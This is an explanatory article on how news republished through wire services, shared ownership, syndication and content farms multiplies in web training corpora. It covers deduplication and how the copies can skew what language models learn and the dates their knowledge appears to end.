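# How republished news distorts what language models learn about recent events

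## How a news report becomes many documents in a training corpus

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text in a very large collection of documents called the training corpus. Developers take much of this corpus from the public web, including news sites. A single news agency story can appear on the agency's own site, in dozens of newspapers that subscribe to the agency, on portals that collect other outlets' articles, and on sites that reword it to earn advertising money. A republication network is a group of sites that carry the same reports through licensing, common ownership, scraping or rewriting.

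A reader who sees the same agency story in twelve newspapers can tell from the credit line that it has one source. Ordinary training doesn't include this check, so the story is treated as twelve separate documents. Researchers have mostly studied the consequences one part at a time, by counting copies in corpora, training models on repeated passages or claims, or questioning finished models. Few have traced a report from its first copy to a chatbot's answer.

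Suppose a news agency reporter writes 400 words about a city council's vote to close an old bridge and presents the closure as a budget cut. The reporter's choice of what to put first and what to blame is the report's framing.

### Who copies, and by what right

| Kind of copy | Who copies | By what right | What usually changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Client outlets of a news agency | Subscription or membership | Headline, length, sometimes the credit |
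| Sister-title copy | Other titles of the same owner | Ownership | Often little beyond the page around the text |
| Syndicated or open-licence copy | Outlets with permission | A licence with conditions | Relative dates, place names, house style |
| Agency exchange | Another news agency | An exchange agreement | Language, wording and order |
| Press-release copy | Any outlet | The issuer's wish for publicity | Credit, which rarely appears |
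| Aggregator copy | A site that mainly republishes other outlets' articles | A licence, or none | Varies from site to site |
| Content-farm copy | A site that mass-produces or rewrites articles for search traffic, advertising money or influence | Usually none | Wording and credit |

The first copies of the bridge story come from a news agency, and they may differ even before any newspaper edits them. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how, in the United States, agency staff edited the stories member papers sent in, local bureaus could edit them again, and newspapers then cut them to fit their space. *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (2023), which draws on newspaper front pages from 1920 to 1989, notes that local papers reproduced agency articles but wrote their own headlines.

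News sites still republish each other's articles, as print newspapers did. Horne and Adalı (2018), in *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, compared articles from 92 news sites between April and July 2017 and kept the pairs that matched almost word for word. About 58% of the republished articles had a different headline. Mainstream sites tended to change a headline's structure, while alternative sites more often changed its emotional tone and bias. A dozen copies of the bridge story could therefore have the same body text under headlines that frame it in several ways.

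Credit lines don't reliably show where a text was first published. Horne and Adalı found identical articles under one author's name at several outlets, usually with no mention of the others. One series, about a fund backed by George Soros, ran on the conspiracy site Infowars days before it ran on Fox News. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, notes that news agencies put only a small part of their copy on their own websites, and that Britain's Press Association had no public site at all. A web archive can therefore hold many copies of a story without the original.

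News outlets with the same owner can republish each other's articles without a licence. Advance Publications owns pennlive.com, cleveland.com and al.com and often shares articles among them, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). *Reading the News* (2026) reports that Bonnier News's Swedish publications also share articles, which leaves many near-duplicates (documents whose text largely matches, with small edits) in the publisher's archive.

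Outside a group, republishing terms vary. ProPublica's *Steal Our Stories* lets others republish most of the newsroom's articles for free if they give credit and a link. They may edit the text only for time, place and style, for example by changing "yesterday" to "last week". ProPublica also asks republishers that use canonical metadata, hidden text that gives a page's preferred address, to put ProPublica's address there, and it forbids use on sites designed to climb search rankings. NOTUS's *Share Our Reporting* requires republishers to get permission each time and to consult NOTUS before changing a headline. The Associated Press terms on a Denver television station's site bar visitors, including crawlers, from publishing, rewriting or redistributing the agency's text. All these terms are weak evidence of what copies on the web actually look like, because republishers may not follow them.

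Agencies also reuse one another's work. The Slovenian Press Agency has few reporters abroad and relies on exchange agreements. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, matched sentences in its English articles with reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other; nearly all the rest tied several sentences together, which fits merging and summarizing better than reprinting. (The matching score also runs high for sentences that resemble each other but differ in meaning, so some of these matches may reflect a shared subject.)

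Content farms are the extreme case. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* describes Worldtimetodays.com, which ran an article on Star Wars fandom a day after Distractify published a very similar one. Both used the same author photo, and the later version addressed "war of stars fans". One author listed on Worldtimetodays.com had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours. This kind of copy is a rewrite, which keeps a report's content but changes its wording.

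### From web page to weights

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic snapshots. Common Crawl also keeps a separate news archive, CC-News, which goes back to August 2016. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) explains that the CC-News crawler finds articles through sites' feeds and news sitemaps, which favours outlets that maintain them. The paper's version of the archive keeps duplicates so that others can study syndication.

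Some publishers block the crawler. Lazzaroni and colleagues see fewer articles after 2023 and suggest that blocking may be the reason. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied state-funded and state-controlled media in web corpora. In the English crawls from late 2024 on, the number of pages from editorially independent outlets fell several-fold, which they attribute to publishers opting out, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The corpus may therefore include an aggregator's copy of the bridge story but not the newspaper with the best version.

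The same web address can also enter the corpus more than once, because successive snapshots capture it again. Li and colleagues took their articles from FineWeb, a large public training corpus whose makers removed copies within each snapshot but not across snapshots. They found that 79 million English articles came from 21 million distinct addresses.

Processing then follows a fairly standard order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a recent model's pipeline, which extracts the main text from each page, cleans it by rules, removes duplicates, and then filters it with models that score quality. Extraction strips menus and advertisements, and often the publication date as well. *CORTEX* (2026) warns that a widely used extraction tool does not reliably recover dates, and its comparison of pipelines shows no metadata extraction for FineWeb or three other well-known corpora. Even a date that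 survives may be wrong, since Nicholls found some articles with stated publication times later than when his crawler fetched them. Without a reliable date, "last week" in a reprint of the bridge story cannot be tied to a particular week.

Deduplication is the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text before training. The simplest form computes a short digital fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Across twelve years of Common Crawl, that alone took *CuraWeb* (2026) from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A single changed character defeats it, however, so developers also look for near-duplicates, and a common yardstick is Jaccard similarity over five-word sequences. List every run of five consecutive words in each text. Then divide the number of distinct runs that both texts contain by the number that occur in at least one:

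J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

The sentences "The city council voted on Monday to close the old bridge" and "The city council voted on Monday to shut the old bridge" differ by one word. Each has 11 words and so seven five-word runs. The first three runs match, and the other four differ because they contain the changed word. The sentences therefore share 3 of 7 + 7 − 3 = 11 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.27.

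One changed word matters much less in a full article, because it affects at most five of several hundred runs. Cuts matter more: if a client paper prints only the first 280 words of the 400-word bridge story, it keeps 276 of the 396 runs, and the similarity is 0.70. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sets its threshold for a copy at 0.6, so this reprint would count as one.

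Detectors that rely on shared wording miss heavily reworded copies. *METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) prints an agency sentence about a motorist who hit the Queen Mother's car next to a tabloid's version of it. The "drink-driver" became a "DRUNK driver", "ran into" became "ploughed into", and the official Daimler became a "limo". A journalist would recognize the source at once, but the two sentences share only one run of words out of 30, a similarity of 0.03.

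When a detector finds a group of copies, the pipeline needs a rule for which one to keep. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and kept the most recently crawled member of each cluster. *Reading the News* keeps the longest article in each group. Both rules are sensible for building a corpus, but neither is designed to keep the original, so the remaining headline and framing may come from whichever client paper was crawled last or ran the longest version.

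Even after deduplication, a document may appear more than once in the training data, because developers often repeat documents they rate highly, as *Olmo 3* did. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) tunes how many times each document appears, and reports better results from setting that number with a quality score than from using duplicate counts alone. *TxT360*, a public corpus, removes copies across all its sources but sorts its documents by how many duplicates were found, so later users could give widely copied documents extra weight again.

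Developers then use the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a document token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 3.0 if p was 0.05 and 0.7 if p was 0.5. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that produce its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss. A document that occurs n times contributes to the loss n times, so it has n chances to change the weights. Twelve copies don't necessarily have twelve times the effect of one, because the corrections shrink as the model gets better at predicting the passage, but they still produce more corrections than a single copy of a rival report. *Olmo 3* trained on a mix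 of 5.9 trillion tokens for about one pass, and in a run like that, nearly all repetition comes from repeated text within the corpus rather than repeated passes over it. Developers can later add newer text by continual pretraining, which works the same way.

### What a model can retain from a copied story

After training on enough copies, a model may memorize the bridge story, meaning that it can reproduce the text word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives a strict test, in which a passage is k-extractable if the model produces all of it exactly when given only the k tokens before it. Looser tests accept near matches, or one success in several attempts. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models made for studying memorization, uses the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prompt and compares the model's next 100 with the original. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that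 a passage wasn't memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that a model can contain text that no one has managed to extract.

Knowing a story is different from being able to recite it. A model shows knowledge when it can answer a question in other words, such as why the council closed the bridge. It might complete the story's second paragraph but fail that question, or answer correctly without being able to recite a line.

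Researchers measure a model's belief as its preference for one statement over a competing one, which implies nothing about inner experience. For facts a model already knew, Metales and colleagues tested whether training had led it to favour a false value over the true one. For the bridge, the competing endings might be "to save money" and "because it was unsafe". *Hubble* uses a similar-looking test, but it compares the probabilities of two paraphrases of the same claim, one of which was in the training data. A preference between them therefore reflects wording and does not measure belief.

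These are all effects of training, which changes the model's weights. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which looks up documents when a user asks a question and places them in the prompt. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the documents don't influence a later conversation unless the system fetches them again. Copies can crowd search results much as they crowd a corpus, but in retrieval a page's address and date may still be available for checking. When Li and colleagues had a system retrieve a country's state media, its answers on territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims. This result is about articles placed in a prompt and doesn't show what the same articles do in pretraining.

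The two routes can combine in one system. Metales and colleagues used one model to judge claims from the reports in its prompt, then trained a second model on the claims the first had accepted. If the first model in such a system treats copies of a report as independent confirmation, training carries the error into the second model's weights.

### Fourteen documents from three reporters

In the same example, two more reporters cover the council's vote, each gathering information separately. One presents the closure as a safety measure, the other as the result of years of neglect. Each of their reports appears on one site, while the agency's report appears on 12, including 11 reprints. The corpus then holds 14 documents about the vote, and 12 (86%) use the budget framing.

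Removing every copy would leave three documents, one per reporter, and the share with the budget framing would fall to 1 in 3, or 33%. But if 6 of the 11 reprints are rewrites and the detector misses them, it removes only the other five. That leaves nine documents, and seven of them, or 78%, carry the budget framing. In general, if the detector misses m reprints, the share is (1 + m) / (3 + m), so missing just one raises it to half.

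The arithmetic is approximate because it assumes that every copy keeps the original framing and that every document has equal weight in training. In practice, new headlines shift the framing, shortened reprints contribute fewer tokens, and a quality filter may drop content farms or repeat the better newspapers. Some reports are also neither straight copies nor fully independent work. Of the 944 newspaper stories in the METER collection, journalists judged 438 to be partly derived from agency copy, with other material added.

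The 33% reflects the number of sources, not whether their claims are true. The agency's reporter may have been the only one to read the council's accounts, in which case the majority is wrong even after a perfect clean-up. Or all three may have relied on the same mistaken official. Metales and colleagues therefore distinguish four properties: whether two texts are similar, whether one derives from the other, whether their authors gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. Their detectors measure similarity and estimate whether one text derives from the other.

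## Counts of copied news in web corpora

The bridge story and its 11 reprints are invented, but Metales and colleagues measured copying in a real news collection. They drew 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, and searched for near-duplicates at other outlets. They found at least one for 37,705 articles, or 18.9%.

Checking every article against every other would take about 20 billion comparisons, so Metales and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. It takes the five-word runs in an article's first 2,000 characters, turns each run into a number with each of 64 hash functions, and keeps the smallest number from each function. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number for any one function equals their Jaccard similarity. The fraction of the 64 numbers that match therefore estimates that similarity, and a pair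 at the study's threshold of 0.6 matches on about 38 of them. They then joined matching articles into copy chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one chain, even if A and C are less alike.

Of the 12,243 resulting chains, 7,550 had two outlets, 3,858 had three to five, 670 had six to ten, and 165 had between 11 and 50. The chains averaged about three articles each, so a developer who kept one article from each would drop roughly 25,500 articles, or 13% of the sample. The bridge story, with its 12 sites, would rank among the 165 largest chains, which make up just over 1% of the total.

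The detector's settings have little effect on the share of articles counted as copied. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the share to 19.9%, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the share to 17.4%. Comparing full texts gives 19.4%. Also counting articles whose last 2,000 characters match gives 20.0%. This catches agency text printed under a locally written opening, but also some unrelated articles that share a closing disclaimer.

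### Why 18.9% is a lower bound

The sample holds only about 28% of the collection it came from, and the detector can link an article only to a copy that is also in the sample. If an article has k near-duplicates elsewhere in the collection, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.72^k

If a count uses a random 28% sample of a corpus, the chance that the sample includes at least one near-duplicate of a given article is 28% when the corpus holds one near-duplicate, 63% when it holds three and 97% when it holds eleven. The count therefore misses most stories that only two outlets ran. It also makes long chains look short, since a sample like this would contain three or four of the bridge story's 12 copies.

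The collection was much smaller than CC-News. If 200,000 articles are 28% of it, it had about 714,000, whereas Lazzaroni and colleagues count 507 million English articles in the whole archive, an average of 4.3 million a month. In a random sample that small, almost no article would appear alongside another copy of itself. The collection therefore probably covered part of the archive more densely, perhaps a limited set of outlets, and it's unclear how typical that part is. The 18.9% is a lower bound for the collection and can't be extrapolated to the whole archive.

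The detector also misses reworded copies, and a later test in the same paper gives some idea of how many. Metales and colleagues picked 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event but had a similarity below 0.2, far too low for the detector to link them. Two authors labelled the pairs without seeing each other's answers. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports of one event, 63 came from the same source, such as a press release or agency story, 40 covered different events, and 22 were unclear. They disagreed about the other 25. Nearly two in five of the same-event pairs with a clear label therefore came from the same source, though their wording barely overlapped. These pairs aren't a random sample of the news, so the figure can't simply be added to the 18.9%.

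Older studies based on human judgement also found that newspapers depended heavily on outside material. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Lewis and others, in which most articles in British national papers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material.

False matches inflate the measured share of copied articles, but they don't explain the result. When Metales and colleagues removed every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, nearly all the false matches in a labelled set of article pairs disappeared, but the share of copied articles stayed at 18.9%.

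### Where the copies came from

That labelled set contained 150 of the detected pairs, each assigned to one kind of dependence.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Share of the 123 real dependences |
|---|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 | 42% |
| Same owner | 40 | 33% |
| Syndication (licensed non-agency content) | 22 | 18% |
| Same press release | 8 | 7% |
| Aggregator | 1 | 1% |
| Detector error | 27 | – |

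Agency stories are the largest group, but they make up only 52 of the 123. A filter that looked for agency credits would therefore miss the other 71, even if every client paper printed the credits correctly. Most of those 71 came from newspaper groups that share articles among their titles and from licensed material such as public-radio stories and columns. All 27 errors came from shared boilerplate, such as login pages and paywall notices.

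An AI assistant drafted the labels from the titles and the first 1,500 characters, with access to the similarity score. To check the labels, two authors labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent and chose the same label for 84. Seven of the 16 disagreements were between shared ownership and agency copy, because newspapers in the same group may all carry the same agency story. The split between those two kinds is therefore less certain than the table suggests. Long chains may also count for too much, since a chain of two articles contains one pair and a chain of 12 can contain 66.

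The single aggregator pair suggests that plain republishing by aggregators was rare among the near-duplicates in this collection, though with 150 pairs the true rate could be as high as about 4%. It is weak evidence about scraper sites in general. A Reuters story reprinted by a scraper would probably count as agency copy, because the label describes the text and not the site's right to use it. The detector would miss a scraper that reworded the story, and a scraper without a news feed might never have entered CC-News. The articles also date from 2017 to 2019, before language models made rewriting nearly free.

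### Ten years of news with the duplicates left in

The best resource for a larger count is the processed version of CC-News that Lazzaroni and colleagues released in 2026. It holds 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, or about 1.19 trillion tokens, enough to serve as a pretraining corpus by itself. Because it keeps duplicates and comes with an index of every string of text, a researcher could take one sentence from an agency story and find every article that reprinted it, usually within a few milliseconds. Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest using the index to trace syndication and identify sites that only republish. However, their own totals include every copy, so an article with 12 copies is counted 12 times.

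The archive includes many small outlets. Its articles come from 103,052 registered domains (site names such as nytimes.com), and two thirds of those are outside the million most popular sites. Lazzaroni and colleagues also compared the archive with a hand-picked list of 154 publishers over the same 48 hours in June 2022. The full archive had 13,119 articles that mentioned Emmanuel Macron, 960 of them from the listed publishers. For "Covid", the figures were 86,453 and 2,695. Some of the remaining articles must be original work by local papers and some must be copies, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

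The crawler relies on feeds and sitemaps, which content farms can publish as easily as newspapers can. Lazzaroni and colleagues added no filter for quality or originality, so the corpus can include articles from content farms. It lacks articles behind a paywall.

Monthly volume peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and began to drop in mid-2023, possibly because publishers blocked the crawler. Lazzaroni and colleagues didn't check that explanation site by site, but they warn that the mix of publishers after late 2023 may lean toward those that still allow the crawler. The share of copied articles could therefore rise after that date because originals are missing, even if nobody is copying more.

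### Repeated captures of one page

Li and colleagues found 79 million English state-media articles in FineWeb at 21 million addresses, an average of 3.8 captures per page. They also matched the addresses of state outlets against FineWeb's multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, which brought the collection to 118 million articles from 136 countries. The FineWeb-2 articles included far fewer repeated captures, and keeping only the latest capture of each page reduced their number from 39 million to 37 million. The difference is probably because FineWeb was deduplicated only within each snapshot, while FineWeb-2 is organized by language rather than by crawl date.

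Few of the repeats were updated stories. Li and colleagues examined 3,000 articles with repeated URLs and found that 59% were identical. The others differed slightly in headers, footers or page layout.

Recaptures and copies affect a corpus differently. A count of copies between outlets, like that of Metales and colleagues, excludes recaptures by design. Merging recaptures does not remove the copies of an agency story published at 12 different addresses. If every page in the bridge example had 3.8 captures, the 14 documents would become about 53, and the budget framing would still have 86% of them. The balance shifts only when some pages get more captures than others. If the crawler captured one of the two independent reports just once, because its newspaper then blocked it, the budget framing's share would rise to about 90%.

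Age could matter in the same way. The crawler had more than a decade to return to a page from 2014, but only a few snapshots could include one from early 2025. If recaptures build up over time, a corpus like FineWeb gives an old news page more weight than a recent one. Li and colleagues don't break down their captures by article age, so the size of any such effect remains a guess.

State media make up between 0.19% and 0.6% of pages in the English corpus, depending on the snapshot. Their share is much higher in some smaller languages, including Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Those figures apply 2025 labels to every year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues note that the share of news pages would be a better measure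 than the share of all pages, but they didn't calculate it.

### Duplicates and leading domains in open corpora

Counts for whole training corpora are older and less specific to news. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora and treated documents as duplicates if their texts were identical. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama model, had at least one exact duplicate. In The Pile the share was over 60%, largely because its makers had deliberately repeated some sources. C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, had none because its makers had removed them.

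These percentages are a poor measure of copied news. The most repeated text in RedPajama was a template for plant-name records, with 213,900 copies. In OSCAR, another web corpus, it was a notice about registering to log in, with 1.8 million copies. The percentages include only exact matches, so they leave out agency stories that were lightly edited. C4's figure of zero is misleading for the same reason, because Elazar and colleagues found clusters of near-duplicates in it, including documents that rearranged the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

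They also found that the New York Times site supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, but these made up less than 0.05% of the total, or at most about 180,000 of 365 million documents. An earlier audit of C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), ranked sites by amount of text and also found several news sites in the top 25, including the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera.

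Such figures can hide a dominant newsroom, because a domain count assigns each page to the site that published it, whoever wrote the text. An agency whose stories appear on 500 newspaper sites adds a little to each site's total and may have almost nothing under its own name. In the bridge example, the domain count shows 14 sites with one document each, although one reporter wrote 12 of the documents. Measuring an agency's real share would require combining the domain count with a detector of copies, which neither of the C4 audits did.

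### Content farms and machine-written pages

Lists of content farms disagree widely. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, announced in March that it had identified more than 3,000 "AI content farms", its term for sites that churn out AI-generated and often inaccurate news to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. Its tracking page, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues' *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, listed 3,006 on March 17. According to the technology site The Decoder, the total had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means an average of about 125 new sites a month, so growth had clearly sped up by the end of that year.

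Four months later, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported on an effort that had found more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. NewsGuard's list isn't growing fast enough to explain a gap that large. The two efforts must differ in what they count as a news site or in how hard they search, and either total could be far below the true number. NewsGuard's definition also doesn't require copying, so it covers sites that invent stories as well as sites that rewrite other people's.

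Some content farms were once ordinary news sites. In September 2026, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) listed the sites linked to a company that buys news outlets and turns them into AI-powered content mills. Twelve days later, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had halted publication, at least for now. If a bought site keeps its address, a corpus can contain years of real local reporting and months of machine-written text under the same domain. A site also stays in Common Crawl's existing snapshots after it stops publishing.

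Two studies of Common Crawl measured machine-written text more systematically, though neither measured news separately. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole sites using 15 pages from each. Among English sites archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of machine-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The 20.9% figure is probably too low, because their detector misses text from the newest models, while their tests on pages from 2014 suggest that they mislabel only about 0.12% of human-written sites. They judged only pages that had passed the quality filter of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, so at least one filter used for training data would have let these pages through.

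Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted pages instead of sites. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least-linked ones, which include a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. A high rate of machine-written text therefore does not show that a least-linked site is a content farm. Similarly, He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do. The rate was lower in American newspapers, where an audit by Russell and others, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, mostly at small local outlets.

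None of these studies measured how much of a training corpus comes from news content farms, and nobody else appears to have published such a figure. Li and colleagues found state media by matching 1,183 web addresses against FineWeb, and the same method could be tried with a list of farms. The result would depend heavily on who compiled the list. The list would also need a date for each site that had changed hands, to separate the old reporting from the new text. This method would count the pages that farms had published, but wouldn't show which were rewrites of someone else's report.

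## Comparisons of model knowledge with corpus counts and dates

Counts of copies show only what a model could have learned from. To study what it did learn, researchers need a finished model whose training corpus is public. Some have compared such a model's accuracy on a fact with the number of documents about it. Others have compared the dates of those documents with the date at which the model's knowledge seems to stop.

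### Document counts and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched training corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document names both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its corpus, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

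That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. In the bridge example, copying raises the number of documents about the vote from 3 to 14, a factor of 4.7. If the trend held for such small numbers, and if a copy had as much effect as any other document, the copies would add about seven points to a model's chance of correctly answering a question about the vote. Kandpal and colleagues tested neither condition.

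Their count is also rough. They read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) counted more strictly in *NanoKnow*. They studied nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from FineWeb. For each question they retrieved up to 100 documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. Accuracy more than doubled between questions with one to five documents that passed this check and questions with more than 50, except at the smallest model size, 561 million parameters, where only about 1% of answers were right.

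The pattern also holds outside English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that in OLMo, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this link appears early in pretraining.

None of these counts separates copies from independent reports. FineWeb-Edu may also contain some of the repeated captures that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb, in which case a "frequent" answer could come from a few pages that the crawler visited many times.

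### Much-copied events are also important events

The number of reprints rises with an event's importance, but so does nearly everything else that might help a model learn about it. When an earthquake kills thousands of people, hundreds of newspapers print the agency story, but many reporters also travel to the scene, volunteers write a Wikipedia page, and newspapers return to the subject on each anniversary. A model that knows the earthquake well could have learned about it from any of these sources.

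*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's corpus. Larger countries tend to appear more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of mentions and area. A model could therefore often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one it has seen more, without having learned either one's area.

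To check whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people who could read the background text. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, and a second one on C4 after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. On those questions, the second model did much worse than the first where there had originally been many relevant documents, and both did badly where there had been few. This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge. But the deletions removed original reports and copies together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model sees a report once instead of 12 times.

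A better comparison would match events by their number of independent reports, then test whether models know more about the events that were reprinted more often. Copy chains like those of Metales and colleagues could provide the counts. Nobody appears to have made this comparison with a finished model, although other researchers have inserted repeated passages into training data.

### Using perplexity to date a model's knowledge

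Comparing several versions of one page avoids much of the problem, because the subject's importance stays about the same while the number of copies differs between versions. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Dated Data* to estimate a model's effective cutoff, the date of the source version that best matches the model's knowledge. This date can differ from the reported cutoff, which is when the developer says the training data end.

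Their measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token. If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been picked at random from four equally likely options. Repeating a passage in training lowers the model's perplexity on it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on a deduplicated C4 had clearly higher perplexity on passages with duplicates in the original corpus, but similar perplexity on unique passages.

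Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then:

1. measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version;
2. dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results for each month and averaged the rest;
3. rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1;
4. took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

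The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its training data. The low point is often broad, so the date is best treated as the middle of a range. The date barely changed between smaller and larger models of the same family, and using 100 pages gave much the same date as using 5,000. Some months' pages may be easier to predict, but that cannot fully explain the results, because different models had their low points at different dates on the same pages.

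For news, Cheng and colleagues used 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The models in this test had web data that ended in 2020, and their perplexity rose early that year, as expected from their known cutoffs.

The newspaper test offers limited reassurance about republished news because it compares different articles from different months, whereas the Wikipedia test compares versions of the same page. Reprints of a 2018 article would make the model more familiar with it, but they wouldn't compete with a 2020 article on another subject. They could compete with a later, corrected version of the same story, but the newspaper test doesn't cover that case.

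### Old pages in new crawls

The Wikipedia test gave much less clear-cut results. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models best fitted versions of Wikipedia from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data from several corpora and searched for copies of the 5,000 pages. For each page, they examined the ten best matches. They kept a match if changing at most 20% of its characters would turn it into one of their saved versions, then assigned it to the month of the version it most resembled. In RedPajama's corpus, over 80% of the Wikipedia copies were versions from before 2023. The largest share came from around mid-2019, the period for which the model's perplexity was lowest.

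Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for the old copies. A new Common Crawl snapshot contains a lot of old text because it records whatever is on the web at the time. A 2023 snapshot can include Wikipedia text from 2016, and some of that text is on other sites, since copies appeared in a corpus that excluded Wikipedia's own domain. Deduplication also missed many repeats. Two documents in C4 differed only in spacing, and other near-duplicates differed only in citation numbers. The official 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contained each page once, so older versions of a page outnumbered the 2023 version.

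The Pile had the opposite balance. Its makers deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, alongside a fairly small amount of web text. Models trained on it had a sharp low point in March 2020. Cheng and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia, a family of research models, trained on a deduplicated Pile. These models had a less sharp and earlier low point, because deduplication had removed the repeats of the newest version and left the older web copies with more influence.

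This is the study's strongest evidence that repetition itself matters, because the two sets of models were trained on nearly the same material. It also shows that removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older.

News corrections raise the same difficulty. If the agency corrects one figure in its bridge story, the corrected version shares nearly all its text with the original, so a near-duplicate detector will probably keep only one of them. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a corpus from 114 monthly Common Crawl releases and removed duplicates only within each month. They noted that checking new months against old ones could delete updated pages in which only a few key facts had changed.

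Like Olmo 3's pipeline, others keep the newest copy. *RedPajama* (2024) describes deduplicating the corpus's second version from the newest snapshot to the oldest. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar rule, which kept under 20% of the pages collected around 2020. The crawler had later collected near-copies of the rest, which gives some idea of how much old text returns in new crawls.

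However, these rules use the crawl date, so if the crawler visits a reprint of the bridge story that was never corrected after it visits the corrected page, a pipeline keeps the uncorrected text.

### Effective cutoffs in newer models

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the Wikipedia test on more recent open models and compared it with a test based on grammar. They gave a model an opening such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether it expected a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The first year for which the present and future forms win is the model's implied current year.

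| Model | Training data end | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
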